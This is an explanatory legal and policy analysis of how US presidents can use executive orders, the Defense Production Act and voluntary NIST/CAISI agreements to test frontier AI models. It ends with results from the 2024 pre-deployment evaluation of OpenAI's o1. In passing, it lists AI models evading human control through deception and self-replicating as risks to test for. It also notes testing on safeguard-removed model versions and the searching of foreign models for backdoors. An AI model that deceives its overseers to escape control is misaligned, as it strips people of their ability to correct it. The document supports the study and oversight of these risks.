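# Executive Orders as a Short-Term Tool for Government Testing of Advanced AI Models

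## What a president can order without Congress

An executive order is a signed directive from the US president to federal agencies. George Washington issued one of the first, asking the heads of his departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines executive orders or gives the president a general power to issue them, but hardly anyone disputes that the power exists. According to *Executive Orders*, a primer written for Congress (Richards, 2021), the main legal requirement is that an order rest either on Article II of the Constitution, which lists the president's own powers, or on a power that Congress has delegated. An order without such a basis has no legal effect.

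Presidents Biden and Trump have both used executive orders to involve the federal government in testing frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Congress has not required such tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) lists a House bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing, but no requirement in force.

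An executive order can move much faster than a bill. Under the usual process, which President Kennedy set in 1962, an agency sends a draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the attorney general checks its form and legality, and the president signs it. Agencies commonly go through three rounds of comments during this process. But the process is based only on Kennedy's own executive order, and presidents have skipped it without legal consequence.

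### What a model evaluation is

In a model evaluation, testers give an AI model a set of tasks and score what it does. To measure hacking ability, they might give the model some tools and record how far it gets in repeated attempts to break into a simulated company network. The UK AI Security Institute ran this kind of test on Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Such tests require access to the model, computing power and specialists, and some subjects also require people with security clearances. Several US agencies could run them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already tests models that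 companies volunteer. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, can work with classified material on hacking, and the Department of Energy has classified knowledge about nuclear weapons. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, is better placed to act on the results.

### Three uses of an order

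The simplest use of an executive order is to direct the president's own subordinates. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026), President Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. That instruction binds only officials. If they miss the 60-day deadline, they answer to the president, and no AI company has broken any rule. According to a 1957 House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001), executive orders usually affect private people only indirectly, because the president has no power over individual citizens unless the Constitution or a statute grants it.

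That exception allows another use of executive orders. Congress has passed many laws that let the president act after finding that certain conditions hold, and an order can invoke such a power. Companies must then comply, because Congress has already made compliance a legal duty. Biden did this in 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defense, to require reports from developers of large models.

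A president can also invite companies to cooperate. In the June 2026 order, Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other early users. He added that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. An invitation requires no legal power over companies, but they may decline it. Ball and Frazier call the developers' agreement the biggest "if" in their own proposal for voluntary testing, though they see reasons for developers to agree: one that skipped testing could be blamed for a later cyberattack, and cooperation may prevent a compulsory scheme. If such pressure grows strong enough, the result is de facto licensing, where release depends in practice on government approval although no law requires a license.

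One directive can combine all three uses. It need not be an executive order, since presidents also act through proclamations, memoranda and national security memoranda, which may have classified parts. Richards finds that these forms do not clearly differ in substance, that each needs a valid source of power, and that a president can usually choose among them unless a statute requires a particular one.

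### Youngstown and Justice Jackson's categories

The leading case on how far an order can reach into private industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest, sued Sawyer, and won in the Supreme Court within eight weeks.

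Truman's lawyers relied on the Constitution rather than a statute. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and described the procedure in one as too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had also considered authorizing emergency seizures in 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes, and had voted the idea down. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that the president's role as commander in chief did not extend to labor disputes at home, and that his duty to execute the laws did not give him the power to make them. In Black's view, Truman was carrying out his own policy, which only Congress could have adopted.

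Three justices dissented. Chief Justice Vinson pointed out that Congress had itself funded a vast rearmament, that the president had to carry it out, and that this required steel. A president who ordered compulsory AI tests to protect military networks would be making much the same argument, which the Court rejected even in wartime.

Courts have since leaned less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence of Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, began from experience as a president's legal adviser, which had taught him that undefined presidential powers carry "practical advantages and grave dangers". He sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject:

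- **Congress has authorized the act**, expressly or by implication. The president then holds all of his own power plus all that Congress can delegate, and courts start from a strong presumption that the act is valid.
- **Congress has said nothing.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the president must rely on independent powers and the outcome tends to turn on events more than on theory. Long practice helps. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a president's withdrawal of public land without any statute, partly because Congress had let at least 252 similar orders stand.
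- **Congress has expressed or implied the opposite.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the act survives only if the subject lies beyond Congress's control altogether. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

The Court later said that real cases fall along a spectrum between these points, but the scheme still separates the possible AI measures fairly well.

Voluntary tests are the legally safest kind for a president to order. Congress has given NIST broad authority to work with industry on technical standards and voluntary commitments, so a president who tells NIST to test models that companies hand over is acting with Congress's authorization. The tests also don't threaten anyone's property or liberty, so a court would have little to weigh.

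The legal authority for a reporting requirement depends entirely on the statute behind it. If Congress authorized the government to collect this information from these companies, the president's authority is at its strongest. Otherwise, the president is demanding private records on his own authority alone, with no tradition of similar orders to support him. Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act authorizes the government to require reports on AI.

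A mandatory test before release has the weakest legal basis of the three. Ball and Frazier looked for a statute that would let the president impose one and found no good candidate. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, interpreted several old statutes more broadly but still concluded that the government could not run a full tracking and licensing regime without new legislation. At best, then, the president would be in the twilight zone. In another concurrence in the steel case, Justice Clark wrote that where Congress has laid down no procedure for a crisis, the president's power to act depends on how grave the situation is. Government lawyers would surely cite that opinion to defend a mandatory test ordered after a serious AI-assisted attack.

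Congress can also take compulsory testing out of the twilight zone. If it debated compulsory testing, rejected it, and passed a voluntary program instead, an order making the tests compulsory would closely resemble Truman's seizure of the steel mills after Taft-Hartley, and the president's power would be at its lowest ebb. A president who wants to keep the option of ordering tests therefore has some reason to prefer no vote in Congress to a losing one.

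### Reading old statutes to cover AI

Because the Constitution gives so little support for a mandatory test, its legality depends largely on how courts read statutes that Congress wrote before anyone had frontier models in mind. Courts sometimes read such statutes broadly. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries because the immigration statute let the president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" whenever he found their entry detrimental to the national interest. The statute's wording was broad, and courts usually defer to the president on that subject.

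Under the major questions doctrine, however, when the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political significance, courts require clear authorization from Congress rather than vague or general words. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to reject several ambitious readings of old laws. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), it held that a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not cover a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that a power to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not cover a nationwide shift away from coal. In 2023, it held that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of debt. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

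The most recent test was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly all imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president respond to foreign threats after declaring a national emergency. Among other powers, the law lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Chief Justice Roberts noted that 16 other words separate "regulate" from "importation", and held that the two words could not support a power to tax imports from any country at any rate for any length of time. When Congress delegated tariff powers, it had always used plain words such as "duty" and set limits. No earlier president had read IEEPA as authorizing tariffs in the law's half century.

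Six justices agreed on that reading of the text. Only three of them, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Those three rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes, and another for tariffs as a matter of foreign affairs. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, and would have relaxed the doctrine in foreign affairs cases.

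The ruling's implications for AI are less settled than the result might suggest. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, had already written that there is "no doubt" that requiring government approval of models would raise a major question, citing more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024 alone. The tariff ruling strengthens their case. A president who claimed a licensing power over AI under a decades-old statute would face Roberts's question about why nobody had seen it before, even after declaring an emergency.

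The votes are harder to predict. The three tariff dissenters had joined earlier major questions decisions, so six justices could be willing to apply the doctrine to an AI license presented as ordinary domestic regulation. If the president presented it as national security, those three might side with him. The outcome could then depend on Kagan and the justices who joined her. Gorsuch complained in his concurrence that they had read other broad statutes generously.

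The ruling also has limits. Much of Roberts's argument rests on the special status of taxation, which the Constitution gives to Congress alone, and an AI test is not a tax. He expressly declined to define how far the power to regulate imports extends. The other powers in IEEPA, which include investigating, blocking and prohibiting transactions, remain available where foreign property is involved. That condition is probably a bigger obstacle to a general testing rule than the ruling is, because an American company releasing its own model to American customers does not obviously involve any foreign property. Ball and Frazier take only a couple of sentences to dismiss IEEPA as a basis for model vetting.

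The amount of power a president claims also matters. Demanding test results that a company already has claims much less power than blocking a model's release, and a court could uphold the demand without deciding whether a president may license AI. Developers could raise First Amendment objections to either measure.

### Money, agency powers and revocation

Even an order that no court would question has practical limits, the most immediate being money, which only Congress can appropriate. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, and the following year a federal appeals court struck the order down in *San Francisco v. Trump*. The court reasoned that the Constitution gives the president no spending power and that Congress had not authorized him to add such conditions, so his power was at what Justice Jackson called its "lowest ebb".

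A president can steer money that Congress has already provided. In a 2025 order, the White House told officials to deny part of a broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws, but only as far as federal law allowed. In the June 2026 order, Trump asked OMB to find out whether any existing grant program had funds to spare for AI tools that detect software flaws. The Congressional Research Service observed that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the AI benchmarking work would get. Testers and computing time cost money every year, so an agency given a new task without new funds has to take the money from other work.

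An order also cannot give an agency powers that Congress withheld. Mark and Scher point out that NIST is a non-regulatory agency whose founding statute covers standards and voluntary commitments but includes no authority to enforce them or to punish anyone who departs from them. Even if a president told NIST to write a very strict AI test, a developer could still release a model that failed it.

Richards notes that a president may normally revoke an earlier order "without delay" and without consulting the other branches. Presidents have repeatedly reversed one rule about union notices in federal contracts. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009. Biden signed his main AI order on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in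 office.

Executive orders do not expire when the president who issued them leaves office, however, so a successor who wants to end one has to revoke it. Wilhelm, another analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes an adviser to George W. Bush who said of one order that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" it. Congress can make an order more durable by writing it into law, sometimes indirectly. In 1937 and again in 1947, the Supreme Court treated spending laws that acknowledged a reorganization by executive order as ratifying it. An appropriations act that funds an AI testing program by name might have a similar effect. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of any order that rests on a power it delegated.

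### Courts and the closing clauses

People who object to an order seldom sue over the order itself. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging federal agencies, does not let courts review the president's own actions, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Plaintiffs therefore wait for an agency to act on the order and sue the responsible officials, which is why the defendant in the steel case was Sawyer, not Truman. A court can then set aside the agency's action if it conflicts with a statute. In 1996 employers defeated an order by President Clinton this way. The order had barred federal contracts with firms that permanently replaced striking workers. An order that made AI tests a condition of federal contracts could face a similar challenge.

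A developer could sue over a mandatory test when an agency demanded its model or blocked a release. A voluntary test may never create an occasion to sue, because a developer that agreed to it has little to complain about and one that declined has formally lost nothing.

Presidents' lawyers also write orders with lawsuits in mind, and most modern orders end with the same few sentences. The June 2026 order is typical. Agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", which limits officials to their statutory powers. Biden used the same phrase in his 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023). Agencies must also act "subject to the availability of appropriations", so officials can justify leaving a task undone if they have no money for it.

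Finally, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Under the voluntary framework that Trump asked for, the government would review a model for no more than 30 days and would protect the developer's secrets. If a review ran to 50 days, the developer could not sue under the order. It would need a contract with the agency, or some other law, to hold the government to those terms.

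## The 2023 order: compulsory reports on large models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of it assigns tasks to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also directs the secretary of commerce to start requiring reports from private companies within 90 days, citing the Defense Production Act as the legal authority.

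The order required reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. It also required them from any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was trained on broad data, and worked in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

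Developers owed the government three kinds of information, on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them (anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer)
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done about the results

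Owners of large clusters had less to report: that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had.

### Disclosure without a duty to test

The order's reporting rules did not require companies to test their models. Biden told NIST to write red-teaming guidelines within 270 days, by late July 2024. Until those guidelines existed, a developer had to report the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. After that, developers would report how their models did in relevant tests based on the guidelines. This wording also assumed that tests had been run without requiring them, so a developer that had run none could truthfully report that it had no results.

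Under Section 4.2, the government would see the companies' own scores on tests that the companies had mostly designed. The section did not give officials access to the models or a way to repeat the tests. It also did not make release depend on the results, so a developer whose model did alarmingly well on a bioweapons test could report the result and release the model the next day.

The reporting requirement also gave developers an incentive to test less, since those that tested more had more to disclose. This incentive was probably weak, because the leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, and a blank answer on a federal questionnaire would have attracted attention.

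Elsewhere in the order, Biden did try to build up the government's own ability to test models. He told the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. But that instruction applied only to officials and did not require any company to supply a model.

### The thresholds

A company can't know before training whether its model will be good at designing weapons, so the definition alone would not have told anyone whether to file. Biden asked the secretary of commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. In the meantime, he set three figures himself:

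- **10^26 operations** of training for any model, where an operation is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication
- **10^23 operations** for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- **10^20 operations per second** of theoretical capacity for a computing cluster in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second

Engineers commonly estimate the computation needed to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

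| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| General | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Mainly biological sequences | 20 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes |

The first row is close to the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. That model used a little over a third of the computation that would have triggered a report. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model when Biden signed the order, used about a fifth of it by common outside estimates, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. The biological model in the third row uses only a thousandth of the computation in the second row but must still be reported. Models of DNA and proteins tend to be much smaller than general language models, so the general threshold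 alone would have missed nearly all of them.

The cluster threshold is consistent with the general threshold of 10^26 operations for models. A cluster that just met its threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform that many operations at its theoretical top speed. Real training runs might reach 40 percent of that speed, so training would take about a month. In 2023 such a cluster required roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Cluster reports would therefore have shown officials where someone could train a reportable model within weeks, even if the owner had no plan to do so.

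Computation is a practical trigger for reporting because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an official can check it against the number of chips and the length of the run. But it measures the resources used to train a model, and the government was concerned with what the model could do. A developer with better data or methods could build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold, and a mediocre model could exceed it. Much of a model's usefulness to an attacker may also come from later work, such as connecting it to hacking tools. When Commerce later proposed to put computing thresholds into a regulation, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objected to them on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The thresholds seem most defensible as an easy way to decide which developers to ask for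 reports, rather than as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

### The information power in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later presidents have used it for purposes ranging from expanding missile production to speeding up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Three of the Act's titles remain in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the president make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work, and Title III lets the president expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the definitions and general provisions.

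Biden cited the Act as a whole, but the power he needed is in section 705, part of Title VII. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as needed to administer the Act. It covers reports, records, sworn testimony and inspections, and Congress has made clear that it extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before using the power, an agency must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and confirm that adequate data are not available elsewhere. Willful refusal to comply is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A large AI developer could easily afford the fine, but its executives would presumably take the prison term seriously.

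The president had delegated the power to survey industry to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had long used that power to question suppliers that the military depends on. Biden could therefore use an existing legal power through an office that had experience with it.

Biden relied on a different law, IEEPA, for the part of section 4.2 that told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for malicious hacking. IEEPA, the emergency law that Trump later used for his tariffs, requires a foreign connection, which these customers supplied. Biden's message to Congress, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, tied the reporting duties to a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress' *The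 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) lists only two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies in Biden's order, and describes both as small next to what the Trump administration built in 2026. The center is a liberal think tank and a critic of Trump, but its comparison seems fair on the narrow point of what section 4.2 required companies to do.

### Whether AI reporting fits a wartime supply law

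Supporters of the reporting requirement can point to the Act's definition of national defense, which is much broader than the term suggests and now includes protecting critical infrastructure. Levin (2025), in Congressional Research Service testimony to a House committee, listed this expansion among Congress's changes to the Act and noted that it widened the purposes the Act may serve. Biden's drafters used the same phrase in section 4.2 and presented AI safety as a question of supply, describing their aim as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". If the armed forces and the power grid come to depend on a few models, the government has an interest in knowing who makes them, whether a foreign spy could steal them, and how they fail.

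Critics think presidents have stretched the Act far beyond production for war. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention that rests on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Grabow's complaint is mainly about subsidies, but it applies to reporting too. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow's report for the Hudson Institute, notes that administrations have used the Act in hundreds of ways, some only loosely related to defense. Some members of Congress objected when Biden used it to expand clean energy production.

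The legal version of this objection is that Biden used an auxiliary power to impose a free-standing safety regulation. Section 705 lets the president gather information to administer the Act, which is about getting industry to make things. Biden had no announced plan to place priority orders for AI models or to subsidize them, so on this view the results of a bioweapons test had nothing to do with administering the Act. The Act's history gives the critics some support. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of the original Act's seven titles expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages. Congress evidently did not want wartime control of industry to become permanent.

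Supporters can reply that Congress kept Title VII in 1953, and that the language on industrial studies answers the objection about purpose. A government studies an industry before deciding whether to buy from it or subsidize it, so it can't be required to have a purchase plan first. Critics might accept that and still object to the demand for red-team results. An ordinary industrial study asks how much an industry can produce and where it depends on foreign parts. Whether a chatbot would help someone grow a pathogen is a question of public safety. If every product hazard counts as a weakness in supply, officials could demand safety data from any industry they call critical. The supporters' best answer is probably that defense buyers have always cared about defects, since an army wouldn't count untested shells as part of its supply.

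The argument is therefore stronger for some items than for others. Reports on computing clusters, planned training and the security of weights look much like traditional industrial surveys. Test results on hacking also fit fairly well, because hackers attack infrastructure. Test results on bioweapons are the hardest to justify as supply information, though they may have been what officials most wanted.

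Section 4.2 would have been less vulnerable to a major questions challenge than a licensing rule, partly because BIS could cite a long record of compulsory surveys. A standing duty to report, imposed on one young industry, was more unusual than those surveys, and a judge might have objected to it. No court ruled on the question.

Section 705 also allows officials to inspect "premises or property", and a president could argue that a model is property and that testing it is a form of inspection. Biden did not try this bolder reading, which would have turned a reporting law into a testing law without a new vote in Congress. Judges would surely have examined it more skeptically than a demand for reports.

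### From surveys to an unfinished rule

Commerce first used surveys, which it could send without writing a regulation. On January 29, 2024, a day after the 90-day deadline, the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report information, including their safety test results. BIS later described its work that year as a pilot survey. The answers stayed confidential, so outsiders could not judge how candid the companies had been or whether officials had learned anything new.

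A survey binds only the companies that receive it, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to know whom to ask and has to ask again whenever it wants fresh answers. A regulation would bind every company that crosses the threshold, including ones BIS has never heard of. On September 11, 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, BIS published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have amended BIS's existing regulations on industrial base surveys. This supported the legal case by presenting AI reporting as an addition to an established program.

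The proposal would have required companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions from BIS, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists development activities, cybersecurity measures and red-teaming results among the topics the reports would have covered. The rule's entry (2024) in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies, adds that covered companies with nothing to report in a quarter would have had to affirm that. This requirement matters for enforcement because a company that wanted to hide a training run would have had to make a false statement to the government rather than just stay silent.

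The public had until October 11, 2024, to comment on the rule (FR Tracker, 2024). BIS did not issue a final rule in the 101 days that then remained of Biden's term.

The delay probably mattered more than any dispute about the wording. If BIS had finished the rule, the reporting duty would have rested on a regulation under the Defense Production Act as well as on Biden's order. To remove the regulation, the new administration would probably have needed another rulemaking, or Congress could have voted to strike it down. Either would have taken longer than revoking the order, though the administration could have declined to enforce the rule in the meantime.

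### Revocation and what outlived it

Trump had campaigned on repealing what he called Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". He revoked it on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, along with many other Biden directives. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. In December 2025, Trump built on Executive Order 14179, citing it in the opening section of the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

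The revocation ended both the instruction for Commerce to require reports and the interim thresholds. The proposed rule lost half of its stated basis and did not advance. Compulsory federal reporting on frontier models had lasted less than a year and had never moved beyond the survey stage.

Some of the work continued because it had never depended on the compulsory powers in section 4.2. The AI Safety Institute at NIST had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models. The Congressional Research Service notes that several tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble ones in the order he had revoked. In 2025, California used the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations to define the frontier models covered by its AI safety statute.

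The power to collect information also survived, because a president cannot revoke a statute. BIS could send AI developers another survey under section 705 without a new executive order, and a future president could tell BIS to revive the 2024 rule. Either step depends on Congress renewing the Act, which has always had an expiry date. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. Section 705 is not among the few provisions exempt from expiry.

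Recent extensions have been short. The Act lapsed in October 2025. The next month, Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, Congress extended it again, to September 30, 2026. The latest extension, to December 11, 2026, came in a stopgap spending law whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026). The law passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and Trump signed it on September 2.

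The president's power to require information from companies might outlast the Act. Section 705 grants that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the expiry clause covers section 705 itself. A company that received a survey after a lapse could argue that section 705 had expired, and the government could reply that the two-year period still applied.

A pending House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill as of mid-August. The bill would limit Title I's priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters, which should please some of the Act's critics. It would also expand the definition of national defense to put more weight on public health events. If Congress passes that change,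 a future administration could more easily argue that the results of testing models for bioweapons risks belong in a Defense Production Act report.

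## The US testing center at NIST: access by agreement

On November 1, 2023, two days after President Biden signed his AI order, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Biden had not mentioned the institute in the order, but he had given NIST several of the tasks the institute took on, including guidelines for red-team testing. The institute could only ask developers for their models, but this gave it access to unreleased systems, which the reports required under Biden's order had never provided.

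### An institute that outlived its order

The institute survived the revocation of Biden's order because its authority did not depend on the order. *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, traces NIST's basic powers to a section of the US Code that is much older than modern AI. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the agency's AI work responds to acts of Congress and the needs of industry as well as to presidential orders. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he removed only one of the reasons for the testing.

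The law allowed the Commerce Department to keep the institute but did not require it to, so the new secretary, Howard Lutnick, could have closed it with a memo. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for an advocacy group, attributes the survival of the institute's core mission to support from both parties, industry groups and the public. The new administration also had its own use for a testing team, comparing American models with Chinese ones.

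Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security measures for too long. The center's duties changed less than this language suggests. The Commerce Department kept it within NIST and told it to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked the center to assess foreign AI systems, including by searching for backdoors, and to argue against burdensome regulation abroad.

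By November 2026 the center had a third name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and access still depends on voluntary agreements.

### What the agreements provide

The institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how two parties intend to work together. The technology journalist Fiona Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements,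 working closely with its British counterpart.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the two older ones to match the new administration's priorities. The administration did not disclose the detailed terms, but NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions gives a much better measure of what a model can do, because a model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero on that task even if it could have written an excellent one. A thief or a user might later get around the refusal.

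The developers get expertise that they would struggle to hire. CAISI convenes the TRAINS taskforce, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes as a group of experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and other agencies. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the exchange as combining the government's knowledge of security threats with the company's experience of running AI systems at large scale. NIST's account does not mention any requirement that a model's release depend on the test results.

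A company breaks no law by declining to sign an agreement or by withdrawing from one later. For 20 months after the first memoranda, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no announced agreement of this kind but could still release models. Meta was not among the five companies with announced agreements in May 2026.

CAISI could still test a model whose developer had refused, but only after its release, so it would learn of a dangerous ability only once the public had access to the model. If the developer published the weights, CAISI could download them and run the model itself. Otherwise it would have to use the same product as any customer, with the safeguards switched on.

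The government is also a large customer, which gives it another way to discourage developers from refusing tests. According to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. A developer that wanted federal sales might then find testing hard to avoid, but a company that sells mainly to the public could ignore this pressure.

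### Two published evaluations

With early access, for example, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5, 2024, and gave OpenAI their findings. They published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on December 18. They compared o1 with two earlier OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

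The testers asked o1 questions with known answers, ran it as an agent with software tools and a limit on the number of steps, and had scientific experts watch it work. Specialists from the NSA and CISA helped the American team with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45 percent), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35 percent). o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them solved. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and got the opposite ranking. At the "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36 percent of the tasks and the best comparison model solved 46 percent.

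These results are less contradictory than they look. With only 40 tasks, a score near 45 percent has a standard error of about eight points, so a lead of four challenges is weak evidence of greater hacking skill in general. The choice of challenges also matters, because several cryptography problems raised o1's score in the American test.

In biology, o1 did about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice research questions, and better when the testers gave it specialized software. The British institute did not publish its biology findings. On tasks that involved improving other AI models, o1 averaged 48 percent of the improvement that the best human work had achieved, against 49 percent for the strongest comparison model. The institutes concluded that, except in cryptography, o1 was largely on a par with models already in use.

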